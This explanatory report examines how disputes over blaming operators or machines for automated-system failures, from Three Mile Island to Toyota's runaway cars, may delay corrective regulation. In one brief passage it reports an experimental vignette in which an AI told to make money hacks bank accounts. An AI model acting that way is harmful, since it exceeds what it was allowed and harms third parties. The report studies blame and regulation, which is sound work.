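# Disputed blame for automated system failures and the delay of corrective regulation

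## Cause, blame and delay

An attribution dispute is a public or legal disagreement over what or who caused a harm in which an automated system played a part. The system might be flight-control software, a trading program or a computer that calculates debts. The parties usually include the company that made the system, the organisation that runs it and its human operator, such as a pilot, driver, trader or clerk. Sometimes they include the person harmed. These disputes can last for years, and the system may go on hurting people in the meantime. Five cases offer evidence on whether the disputes delay the rules and fixes that would prevent further harm, and whether they change what those rules say. The cases are the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the 2010 flash crash on American stock markets, crashes of cars with driver-assistance software, automated demands for repayment of welfare benefits, and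 the British Post Office's prosecutions of branch managers based on data from its Horizon accounting software.

### Three questions in one argument

People who argue over an accident tend to treat what caused it, who is to blame and who must pay as one question. A cause is a factor without which the harm would not have happened, or would have been less likely, and one event usually has several. Blame is the judgement that a person or organisation did wrong and is answerable for the harm. Liability is the legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty.

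An invented case shows how much answers about cause and blame can differ. A hospital pump feeds a painkiller into a patient's vein and automatically adjusts the rate using a sensor clipped to the patient's finger. One night the clip slips. The software treats the bad signal as a sign of pain and raises the rate. The pump sounds an alarm, but it uses the same tone for "dose too high" and "battery low". The nurse has silenced a dozen battery alarms that week and silences this one too. The patient suffers brain damage.

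The slipped clip, the software's response, the shared tone and the nurse's press of a button all caused the injury. If any one of them had been absent, the patient would probably have been fine. Blame usually depends on what people knew and what they could control, so it can differ even when the causes are the same. The nurse controlled the button but had no way to tell one alarm from the other. If two other hospitals had already complained to the maker about the tone, most of the blame belongs to the maker. If the maker had tested the alarm on nurses at length and none of them had confused the two warnings, perhaps nobody deserves much blame.

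According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, courts in English-speaking countries usually begin with a "but for" test, asking whether the victim would have suffered the harm but for the defendant's act. They then add a requirement of "proximate" or "legal" cause, which has no precise definition and which some theorists regard as a question of policy. A defendant whose act was only one of several causes can still be liable for all the damages. A later human act can break the causal chain between an earlier defendant and the harm, but only under narrow conditions. One is that the later actor was highly culpable, usually through intent or recklessness, and ordinary carelessness is not enough. A nurse's carelessness would therefore probably not relieve the pump's maker of liability.

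Liability and blame can also fall on entirely different people. Under strict liability, which imposes a duty to pay regardless of fault, a maker who did everything right may still owe damages. If a technician from another firm had noticed the shared tone the week before and told nobody, many people would blame the technician, and a warning might have prevented the injury. But courts usually impose no liability for failing to prevent harm, with exceptions such as when the person had a special duty towards the victim or created the danger.

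Aviation bodies have argued for years over whether accident reports should keep using the word "cause" when readers confuse it with blame. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body that sets the standards for air accident investigation, defines causes as the actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to an accident, and adds that identifying them implies neither fault nor liability. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, still wants the word removed. In *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023), it argues that the paragraph headed "causes" is often the only one the media read, and that the public takes it as a list of culprits. ICCAIA, the joint council of aircraft manufacturers' associations, raised a similar concern in 2008. Both groups represent people whom an official finding of cause can embarrass, but others describe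 the same effect. A RAND study from 2000, which the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) quotes at length, reported that interested parties on all sides of American crash litigation called the official finding of probable cause the "roadmap to liability".

### Triggers, contributing causes and design conditions

Causes also differ in kind. A trigger is the event that sets the harm in motion, here the slipping clip. A contributing cause is any other factor that made the harm possible or more likely, such as the nurse's decision to silence the alarm or a short-staffed ward. A design condition is a contributing cause that somebody built into the system or its surroundings beforehand, such as the shared tone, or software that responds to a missing signal by giving more of the drug. The design condition was also present on the nights when nothing went wrong, and it will remain until somebody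 changes it.

Safety researchers care about the distinction because of that persistence. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (Wong and Pawlicki, 2025), a survey for hospital radiation departments, describes psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which every safety barrier has holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. Reason separated "active failures" close to the accident, such as a slip by frontline staff, from "latent conditions" deeper in the system, such as flawed equipment or poor training. One latent condition can lead to many different frontline errors. Retraining the nurse addresses only one of those errors, while changing the tone also helps every other nurse who would have made the same mistake.

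Investigators define causal terms differently. NASA uses "root cause" for an underlying factor whose removal would have prevented the event, and "contributing factor" for one whose removal alone would not have. ICAO uses "contributing factor" for anything whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. The shared tone is therefore a root cause in NASA's terms and a contributing factor in ICAO's, so two reports with the same facts can appear to conflict. ICAO's training material now discourages the search for a single culprit. The slides for ICAO's *Systems Investigations* describe an accident as the product of several factors, each necessary but sufficient only in combination.

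### Where investigators stop

Every cause has causes of its own, so an investigator has to stop somewhere. In *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued that naming causes after an accident depends on a pragmatic "stop-rule". Investigators often stop at something they can fix. The Human Diver's *Stop Rules* (2026), an essay by a diving-safety trainer, summarises a 2010 study based on interviews with 22 accident investigators in fields from rail to nuclear power. The reason they most often gave for stopping was that they had reached a level at which they could write a remedy.

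The same applies to the pump. The hospital's investigator can change how nurses work, and stops at what the nurse did. The maker's engineer can redesign the clip, and stops at the clip. An official who writes standards for medical devices goes on to the shared tone, and someone studying the approval process may go further still, to a test procedure that checked the two alarms separately but never together. All four have found a real cause. If they then quarrel in public, more evidence will not settle the dispute, because they disagree about where to stop tracing causes, not about what happened.

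The official rules for when to stop an investigation also leave room for this. Under the guidelines in ATSB's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008), Australian investigators continue as long as they keep finding significant problems that some organisation could practicably address, and stop when they reach factors nobody could reasonably be expected to deal with. Investigators must judge what is practicable, and a small operator and a national regulator will judge it differently.

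How investigators judge each cause matters as much as where they stop tracing causes. They can test whether the accident would probably have been avoided without a given factor. ATSB calls this the relative-to-occurrence approach, and courts use it too. Or they can work link by link, testing each factor only against the next one in the chain. ATSB uses the link-by-link approach and counts a factor as contributing if there is a likelihood above 66 per cent that the next link would not have occurred without it.

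ATSB's method and a civil court's can identify different causes for the same injury. Suppose a better test procedure would have had a 70 per cent chance of giving the pump separate tones, separate tones would have had a 70 per cent chance of preventing the nurse from silencing the alarm, and leaving the alarm on would have had a 70 per cent chance of preventing the patient's injury. Every link passes ATSB's threshold, so the report would list the test procedure, the shared tone and the nurse's act as contributing factors. A civil court requires that each factor, more likely than not, made the difference to the injury itself. If the links are independent and each factor affects the injury only through the next link, the probability is 70 per cent for the nurse's act, 49 per cent (0.7 × 0.7) for the shared tone and 34 per cent for the test procedure. An investigator who used the court's method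 would therefore name only the nurse.

ATSB describes a dilemma in which the findings that would do most for safety are often the hardest to justify. It wrote this in defence of its own method, which has the drawback that outsiders easily mistake a remote link for an accusation. After a small airliner flew into terrain near Lockhart River in Queensland in 2005, ATSB found that weaknesses in the aviation regulator's oversight had contributed to its failure to detect the operator's poor safety management, which in turn had influenced the crew's actions. The regulator's chief executive replied that he did not accept that his agency had "caused the errors on the flight deck". ATSB had not claimed that it had. The two sides were answering different questions, but the public saw a dispute over blame.

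### Corrective regulation and how to time it

Corrective regulation is any binding step by a public authority meant to stop a harm from recurring. An interim measure is quick and reversible, such as a grounding, a trading halt or a suspended permit. A lasting rule is a permanent change in law, design standard, certification or procedure. The definition excludes non-binding steps that also make people safer, such as a maker's voluntary software update or a recommendation from accident investigators such as ATSB, which has no power to carry out its own proposals.

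The cause an authority accepts affects what the rule requires as well as when it arrives. An authority that accepts the nurse as the cause will probably require training, while one that accepts the tone will write a design standard, which moves the cost from hospitals to manufacturers. The parties to a dispute therefore have a stake in which cause is accepted, even if the rule would arrive on the same day either way.

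This report measures delay by three intervals, all starting from the first known harm. That is the earliest harm that the maker, the organisation running the system or a public authority knew about. The table illustrates the intervals with invented dates for the pump.

| Interval | Ends with | In the pump example |
|---|---|---|
| To the first interim measure | A binding temporary step | 19 days: the regulator bans the automatic mode |
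| To the first lasting rule | A permanent requirement in force | 30 months: a standard demands separate alarm tones |
| To the end of the dispute | A final ruling, a settlement, or the main parties ceasing to contest the cause | 63 months: the last appeal fails |

The end of a dispute is the hardest point to date. Some disputes end gradually. Others are still going on, so only the minimum length of the interval is known.

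In the pump example, both forms of protection came before the dispute ended, so the regulator did not need a settled answer before it could act. The dispute may still have slowed the regulator down. Perhaps the standard would have taken only 18 months if the maker had accepted the tone as a cause on the first day.

### What a long interval does not prove

Thirty months sounds slow, but the dispute may not account for all of it. The dispute delayed the rule only if the rule would have come sooner without it, which is the same "but for" test that applies to any other causal claim.

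Delay often has explanations other than a dispute over blame. The ATSB warns that evidence can be vague, incomplete or contradictory, and that reviewing it may send investigators back to collect more. IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a glance* gives twelve months, "if possible", as the period for publishing a final report on an air accident, so a wait of less than a year for an official cause is little evidence of obstruction. Engineers may need time to design a fix that does not create a new hazard. The authority may lack the legal power to act, or may rightly want to know the cause before it imposes a remedy.

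An accident's prominence can separately cause a dispute and a delay. The RAND study found that the American investigators' standard for a "probable" cause rose with the publicity around a crash, and that trying to meet this changing standard made it harder to finish on time. Famous accidents also draw more lawyers. A comparison of famous and obscure accidents would therefore show disputes and delays occurring together, even if neither affected the other.

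Delay can also lead to disputes over blame. At a 2008 ICAO meeting, some member states defended the word "cause", arguing that interested parties would draw their own conclusions if no official source gave a definite cause. If they were right, disputes are more likely when an authority is slow to name one.

The best test of whether a dispute over blame delayed regulation is a comparison with a similar harm whose cause nobody contested, handled by the same authority with the same legal powers and an equally difficult repair. Suppose a second pump had a similar alarm fault, its maker admitted the fault at once, and the separate-tone standard still took 28 months. The dispute over the first pump would then account for about two months of its 30. If the second standard had taken eight months, the dispute would appear to account for about 22. Such close matches are rare. A weaker test is to compare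 authorities in different countries that faced the same accident and the same dispute. If one acted in days and another took months, the dispute alone cannot explain the difference, though differences in legal power or caution might.

Where no good comparison exists, evidence from within a single case can help show whether a dispute over blame delayed regulation. Records showing that officials held back a measure that was ready because the parties disagreed about the cause are strong evidence, while a mere overlap between the dispute and the delay is weaker evidence. Famous cases need particular care because a disputed accident that leads to a fix within a month seldom becomes famous. A collection of famous failures would therefore contain long delays even if disputes, on average, did not delay regulation.

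## The view that disputes over blame delay protection

Some writers on technology and regulation hold that quarrels over blame help to cause the delay. At its strongest, their case rests on four premises:

1. The first public explanation of a failure tends to name the human operator.
2. That explanation picks the remedy, such as a warning, retraining or a prosecution.
3. The system keeps running until the explanation fails.
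4. Those who control the system gain from doubt about the cause, and sometimes sustain it.

The premises come from different fields, and most of the writers who supply them were not writing about delay, but the premises build on one another. Blaming the operator leads to a remedy aimed at the operator, which leaves the machine unchanged. A wrong explanation could then last for years because some parties benefit from doubt.

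### The operator as crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that human operators of automated systems take the blame for failures over which they had little control, which preserves the technology's reputation. The term "moral crumple zone" compares these operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup water could not get through because somebody had left valves closed after a test two days earlier. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, and the reading the operators relied on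 suggested there was too much water, so they switched off pumps that had started automatically. More than a third of the core melted.

The operators did make a serious mistake. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". When the nuclear regulator reported, the Associated Press mentioned the operators in its first paragraph and the poor design of control rooms at the end. The managers, who had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running, got much less attention.

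Elish's second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the Pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air too steeply to hold the aircraft up. One pilot pulled the nose up, and the angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. French investigators listed the icing, the aircraft's feedback to the crew, training and the crew's response as factors. American news outlets led with the pilots' role. CNN's report mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the tubes.

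The law also tends to place blame on the operator. Elish and Hwang (2015), in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, traced American autopilot lawsuits back to the 1950s and found that courts had little trouble applying existing rules to the new machines. A federal regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, whether or not the autopilot is flying it. A separate standard requires only that an autopilot leave the pilot three seconds to respond after recognising a malfunction in climb, cruise or descent, and one second near the ground. Elish and Hwang knew of no research behind those figures. If a crash begins in the handover between machine and pilot, the autopilot has met its standard, and only the pilot can officially have failed. They call the operator a "liability sponge", and pilot error "the most convenient explanation for all parties except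 the pilot".

These cases were selected, though, so they cannot show how often the operator is blamed first. Elish herself gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. A *New York Times* headline attributed the harm to a "Computer Mistake". The technicians had no way to see that anything was wrong, and inquiries had been going on for months before the story became public. Elish concludes that crumple zones tend to form just after a highly publicised accident. What operators know and can do also matters. At Three Mile Island and over the Atlantic, the people at the controls knew that something was wrong and seemed to have had a chance to prevent disaster.

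### How people divide blame between humans and machines

Headlines matter less if the public does not believe them. Two of the best-known psychological findings on how people split blame between a human and a machine seem to contradict each other.

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (*Nature Human Behaviour*), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked Americans about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could step in, and either could be a person or a machine. In one version, only the second driver erred, by swerving from the main driver's safe course into the pedestrian. In the other, both erred, because the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver did nothing. Participants rated on a 100-point scale how blameworthy each driver was and how far each had caused the death.

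When only one driver erred, participants blamed that driver, and whether it was a person or a machine made no reliable difference. When both erred, they blamed the human more because they were lenient towards the machine. As main driver, the machine received a blame rating of 57 for the same mistake when a human was supervising and 68 when a second machine was supervising. How much more participants blamed the human varied a great deal across the five studies.

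| Study | People in the analysis | What they read | Extra blame on the human, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short crash descriptions | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short crash descriptions | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | A dilemma: hit one pedestrian or five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper reports | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US | Realistic newspaper reports | 2.6 |

The best sample produced the smallest gap, 2.6 points, when the machine scored about 66. The gap is statistically significant but would probably not decide many arguments about blame. Still, 33 of 40 demographic subgroups leaned towards blaming the human.

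A 2021 study in the journal *Risk Analysis* found the opposite. Peng Liu of Tianjin University and colleagues ran four experiments on imaginary crashes of partly automated cars, some caused by the human driver and some by the automation. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (2021), participants assigned more blame and responsibility to the automation and its manufacturer when the automation caused the crash than when a human did. They also judged crashes caused by the automation more severe, whether the victim was injured or killed, and thought the victim deserved more compensation. *The road ahead for semi-autonomous vehicle crash liability* (2021), from the insurance trade outlet PropertyCasualty360, reports that participants were also more willing to shift fault from a human driver to others than from the automation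 to others.

Awad and colleagues asked how people divide blame between two culprits in a single crash, while Liu's team compared crashes with different culprits and asked which made people angrier. A person can be harsher on a machine that fails alone than on a human who fails alone, and still blame the human more when the two fail together. This reading fits the results of Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), who, in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, gave 198 people stories about a lone driver's mistakes and found that they blamed machine drivers more than human ones. Awad co-wrote both this paper and the one on shared blame, so the difference between their results is unlikely to reflect rival laboratories. The reconciliation is incomplete, because Awad and colleagues also included crashes in which only one driver erred, and there they found no reliable tendency to blame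 machines more.

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested variations of the question without exactly repeating either design. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who’s to Blame*, ran three studies with 628 people in which a human and a machine each acted independently, in settings that included driving, medicine and war. Participants blamed whoever had broken a norm, whether human or machine. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, described a bank team that made a harmful lending mistake. In four studies with about 1,800 participants, people held a human member 7 to 14 points more responsible, out of 100, when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person. These differences were small to fairly large, at 0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations. The effect held when participants imagined themselves as the human. Nyilasy and colleagues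 attributed it to a belief that the AI had little freedom to act otherwise. They did not register their predictions in advance, which leaves more room for chance findings.

Beliefs about who had control may explain much of the disagreement over blame. In the first experiment of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user asked an AI system to make money and the system did so by hacking bank accounts. Participants judged the AI, which had chosen the harmful means, more severely than the user on every measure. However, Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues found in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* that people blame a human more merely because the human could in theory have taken control.

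When people assign blame, whether someone could in theory have taken control can matter more than how able they were to do so in practice. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022), participants accepted that a driver had become less aware of the road and less able to step in, but still put most of the responsibility on that driver. This is the closest laboratory result to a moral crumple zone, and it applies mainly to systems that a person is supposed to supervise. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, found that blame moves to others as a driver's or soldier's involvement shrinks.

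Blaming an AI system does not necessarily put pressure on the company behind it either. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to harm. About 36 per cent assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the blame again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system. Three participants had begun with the same split of 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. One moved all 15 points to the company, another spread them in proportion, and the third cut the company's share to 30 and raised the victim's to 25. In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user took on some of its share.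 After allowing for people who scaled every share up in proportion, the number was 26 of 95. A victim who is assigned fault can lose compensation, so blaming the AI can leave the company paying less.

### How the explanation picks the remedy

The political scientist Deborah Stone supplied the theory behind the second premise in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989). She argued that a bad condition becomes a political problem when people stop seeing it as fate and start blaming human action. She sorted their stories into four types. In an accidental story, nobody acts on purpose, and the damage comes from something like a storm or a machine out of control. In an intentional story, somebody wants the harm. In a mechanical story, somebody acts through an intermediary, such as a machine or a person following orders. In an inadvertent story, people act on purpose but are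 careless or don't foresee the consequences.

The types matter because a causal story identifies who must stop, change, pay or face punishment. It also gives authority to whoever claims to know the cure. In the pump example, that would be trainers if the story is about the nurse and engineers if it is about the alarm. Stone therefore expected the parties to fight over the story, with the accused arguing for something closer to accident and their critics for something closer to intent.

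One of the lawsuits that Elish and Hwang describe illustrates this premise. After a passenger aircraft flew into a mountain, the plaintiff argued that the crew had unknowingly switched off part of the automatic control system because the switch had no guard. The manufacturer, Bendix, pointed to a warning about accidental operation in its equipment manual. In 1962 the court accepted the warning as a kind of guard. Once the crash was attributed to negligent use of the switch, the warning was a sufficient remedy and no redesign was required.

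Elish also discusses an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, with a safety driver at the wheel. Soon afterwards the city's police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Two months later federal investigators reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian and that the car's own emergency braking was disabled while Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors still charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

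The main objection is that regulators may choose a remedy first and then favor the explanation that supports it. Stone treated causal stories as tools that people choose for a purpose, and under Rasmussen's stop-rule, investigators similarly tend to stop at a cause they can fix. A regulator who prefers training because it is cheap will find pilot error a convincing explanation, and settling the dispute over blame would not change the rule. Explanations are also less mutually exclusive than the view requires. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures", but one of its central recommendations, made in the year of the accident, was better design of the interface between operators and machines.

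### Whether the system keeps running

The third premise, on which the claim about delay depends, has the least direct evidence. Awad and colleagues draw a historical parallel with American carmakers, who had little to fear from lawsuits by injured occupants before the 1960s because people attributed crashes to driver error. Carmakers did not have to improve their designs until legislation required cars to protect people in a crash. Awad and colleagues expect carmakers to feel similarly little pressure to improve cars that share control with a driver if jurors blame the machine too little when both have erred. They warn of a public "under-reaction" and recommend federal rules so that juries do not set the standard. Liu's team, based on its own results, warned policymakers of the opposite, an over-reaction to crashes that automation causes.

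Disputed blame may have delayed car safety regulation, but so may the lack of a regulator. Until 1966 no federal agency had the power to set general safety standards for new cars, and even if the public had blamed manufacturers from the start, Congress would still have had to create one. More recent examples of disputed blame include the Boeing 737 MAX, which stayed in service after its first crash while blame fell partly on the pilots, and carmakers' statements that drivers had failed to supervise their cars.

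Two of Elish's cases count against the premise. In August 2009, about three months after Flight 447 crashed, Europe's aviation regulator ordered airlines to replace the type of Pitot tube fitted to the plane. Investigators did not recover the flight recorders until 2011, and the headlines about the pilots came with the final report in 2012. In Arizona, the governor suspended Uber's permission to test eight days after the pedestrian died, while the police chief was still blaming the driver. Both the regulator and the governor acted before blame was settled, but they also had something obvious to act on, a sensor with a known fault in one case and a single company's test cars in the other. The premise is more plausible where the operator's mistake seems to explain everything and nobody outside the company has a particular component to suspect.

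The Therac-25 case poses a different problem for the premise. The press blamed the computer, but patients had already suffered repeated overdoses before the public knew, which shows that harm can continue for a long time without a scapegoat.

### Who gains from doubt

The fourth premise draws on work about tobacco and chemicals. David Michaels, an epidemiologist who later ran the American workplace safety agency, took the title of *Doubt Is Their Product* (2008) from a 1969 tobacco company memo that included the words "Doubt is our product". He described how manufacturers paid consultants to reanalyse unwelcome studies and call for more research before any rule. In one of his cases, aspirin makers disputed evidence linking their product to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal childhood illness. Doctors were warned by the early 1980s, but packets did not have to carry a warning until 1986.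 In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway showed that a small group of prominent scientists, some with ties to the tobacco industry, went on to contest the evidence on acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. These campaigns could delay regulation by keeping the scientific argument open, even if they never won it.

Doubt alone is not a sign of bad faith. The investigators of Flight 447 worked for two years without the flight recorders and had good reason to be unsure. By contrast, the companies in the cases that Michaels, Oreskes and Conway describe were more confident about the danger in their private records than in their public statements. Their experts attacked studies that found harm but not those that found none, and their demands for proof tended to grow as the evidence came in. Someone who is honestly uncertain can usually say what finding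 would change their mind and is willing to let others look for it.

Makers of automated systems can benefit from doubt with much less effort. Elish and Hwang point out that a crash destroys most of the physical evidence, and that malfunctions became harder to prove as electronic parts replaced mechanical ones. When expert witnesses conflict, a case against an autopilot maker is extremely difficult to win. The burden of proof usually rests with the person who sues, who loses if the cause cannot be shown. A maker can therefore leave the cause unexplained and still win, without hiring scientists.

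Doubt about who made a decision can also delay protection. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) discusses a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth over an algorithm called nH Predict. The families suing allege that the company knew 90 per cent of the tool's denials of care were wrong and counted on fewer than 1 per cent of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made every decision. Killoran and Park argue that when responsibility spreads across developers, administrators and software, "no actor is clearly responsible, and nothing changes".

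However, a motive to prolong doubt does not prove that a company has done so. A company with a safe product gains from doubt just as much as one hiding a defect, and the allegations against UnitedHealth are still before the court. The tobacco comparison is also limited, because Oreskes and Conway could check the doubters' claims against research that most scientists accepted. No such research exists after a single crash, so outsiders find it much harder to tell whether a manufacturer is stalling or is unsure of the cause.

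Killoran and Park also give a reason to think public blame can speed up protection, even when people blame a machine that cannot be responsible. They treat blame as evidence about what failed. Complaints that nobody understands the system indicate a lack of transparency, while complaints that staff could not overrule it indicate that the design has taken too much control away from people. A regulator who sorted complaints this way might learn where to look before any court had ruled. Killoran and Park call for research linking such complaints to legal outcomes, and until somebody does it, how much time this would save, if any, is unknown.

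## The view that regulators should establish the cause first

Public complaints help a regulator only when they identify the right part of the system, and sometimes thousands of people blame the wrong one. People who think regulators should establish the cause before acting start from this risk. A rule aimed at the wrong cause costs money, leaves the real hazard in place and is hard to repeal. It also gives everyone a reason to stop looking for the real one. In the pump example, officials who had ordered retraining for every nurse might have thought the problem solved until the next injury.

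### Rules written after disasters

In *Policy Shock* (2017), the historian Edward Balleisen and his co-editors compare how industrialised democracies responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. Some governments tightened standards or reorganised agencies, while others made cosmetic changes that disguised inaction. The book also has a chapter on commissions of inquiry and safety boards, which can find out what went wrong before anyone decides what to change.

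In the book's concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues cite a 1999 article by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who warned of "availability cascades". People judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example. News reports supply examples, which prompt more complaints and more reports, until officials feel they must respond to a risk that nobody has measured. Another legal scholar, Roberta Romano, has argued that legislators rewrite financial law during crises, when they know least about what went wrong, and that the American system then makes their mistakes very hard to correct. She proposes that such laws expire after a few years unless Congress renews them.

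It is debatable how hard these rules are to undo. Giannetti (2026), in a paper for a European Central Bank forum, describes the United States easing bank capital requirements and Britain reviewing the rule that separates everyday banking from riskier business. Both sets of rules followed the 2008 crisis. Governments can loosen crisis rules, but here it took them well over a decade.

The American federal standard on car accelerators is a clearer example of a rule that officials could not update. It dates from the time when a cable or linkage joined the pedal to the throttle, the valve that controls how much air reaches the engine, and it covers one kind of failure, a disconnection. In 2002 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed extending the standard's test to electronic throttles. It withdrew the proposal in 2004, tried again in 2012 and withdrew that proposal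 in 2019. In its notice of the second withdrawal, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems* (2019), the agency wrote that it did not know whether disconnection was an appreciable risk in an electronic system.

The same notice is a good official defence of waiting. NHTSA had no test data, complaints or defect reports showing that electrical disconnections were a safety problem, so it doubted that a standard addressing them would protect anyone. American aviation officials also said they needed data when they held off grounding the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019.

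### Toyota's runaway cars

In March 2007 NHTSA opened an investigation into a Lexus model made by Toyota, after five complaints alleging three crashes and seven injuries. Investigators suspected that a thick rubber floor mat could slide forward and trap the accelerator. A fatal crash in San Jose that July appeared to have the same cause. According to a later U.S. Department of Transportation timeline, NHTSA told Toyota in September that a recall was necessary, and Toyota recalled 55,000 mats.

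The recall dealt with the mats but not the shape of the pedal, which still allowed a mat to catch it. On 28 August 2009 a Lexus that a dealer had lent to a customer crashed in Santee, California, killing four people. The car had a mat from a different Lexus model, and the previous driver had told the dealer about a trapped pedal. NHTSA then told Toyota that recalling mats was not enough. In October Toyota recalled 3.8 million vehicles to reshape the pedals and the floor beneath them. In January 2010 it recalled another 2.3 million because some pedals could stick without any mat. Toyota had known about the sticking pedals for more than four months, although the law gave it five working days to report a defect.

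By then many people suspected the electronics. Toyota had replaced the mechanical link between pedal and throttle with sensors and software, and drivers said their cars had accelerated while they were pressing the brake. After hearings in February 2010, Congress asked NHTSA to find out whether software or electronics could cause the acceleration, and NHTSA brought in NASA engineers. They spent ten months analysing more than 280,000 lines of code and exposing cars to strong electromagnetic radiation.

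NASA's engineers found no electronic cause for the unintended acceleration of Toyota cars. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System*, the transport secretary, Ray LaHood, announced in February 2011 that there was none, adding "Period". The engineers had been more careful. NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) reports that two faults could in theory combine to open the throttle, but that NASA had no evidence of this happening on the road and no reason to think it likely.

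NHTSA concluded that a mat had probably trapped the pedal in the few long, high-speed incidents, which were the most dangerous. Most complaints, however, concerned cars that had been stationary or moving very slowly, and NHTSA thought those drivers had most likely pressed the accelerator by mistake. When it inspected crashed cars in 2010, the event recorders showed that drivers had been pressing the accelerator and had braked only in the last second or so, or not at all, except in one case where the pedal was trapped. NHTSA and NASA both concluded that publicity was the main influence on the timing and number of complaints, as Kuran and Sunstein would predict. The psychologist Richard Schmidt went further and suggested that perhaps every crash in the 2009–2010 surge was a pedal error, though this is hard to reconcile with the trapped pedals.

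Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy that had pressed the case against Toyota, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for outsiders to check how the engineers reached their conclusions. In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable for a 2007 crash in which the 2005 Camry Jean Bookout was driving failed to slow down after leaving a highway and ran into an embankment. The crash injured her badly and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, a software expert who had examined Toyota's code for the plaintiffs, testified that a small corruption of memory could stop part of the program and leave the throttle open without the safeguards catching it. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, and Toyota settled before the jurors decided on punitive damages.

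The verdict and the federal study conflict less than they seem to, because they addressed different questions. NASA's engineers asked whether the electronics were a likely explanation for the complaints in general. The jurors had to decide, after hearing experts hired by each side, whether a defect had more likely than not caused one crash. The failure that Barr described might leave no physical trace, so his theory was hard to prove and almost impossible to rule out. A regulator who waits for everyone to agree on such a question could wait indefinitely, but NHTSA waited for a competent official answer, which took ten months.

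In March 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to settle a federal criminal case, and admitted misleading the public about the mats and the sticking pedals. The case did not concern the electronics. In 2009 the company had assured customers that it had dealt with the root cause, although it already knew that pedals could stick and had not recalled every model at risk. The best-proven delay therefore came from a company keeping quiet about a cause it knew, which the argument for waiting does little to justify. The dispute over the electronics did not delay the pedal recalls, because most of them came before Congress asked for the study.

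That dispute did matter for one proposed rule, on brake overrides. A brake override is software that cuts engine power when both pedals are pressed. Safety Research & Strategies argued that Toyota had passed up a chance to install one in 2007. NASA's engineers called it a "broad overarching defense against unintended engine power", since it can help whether a mat, a sticking pedal or some unknown fault is holding the throttle open. It doesn't help a driver who presses only the accelerator, as probably happened in most of the complaints.

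In April 2012, NHTSA proposed to make the brake-throttle override compulsory. By then nearly all manufacturers had fitted it to their new cars, and by the 2018 model year every light vehicle on sale in the United States had one. NHTSA withdrew the proposal as unnecessary in May 2019, in the same notice that ended the attempt to update the throttle standard. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the carmakers' trade group agreed. Automotive Fleet's *NHTSA Withdraws Brake-Throttle Override Mandate* (2019) reported safety advocates' objection that companies might have installed the software only because a rule was pending, and could later drop it or sell it as an extra.

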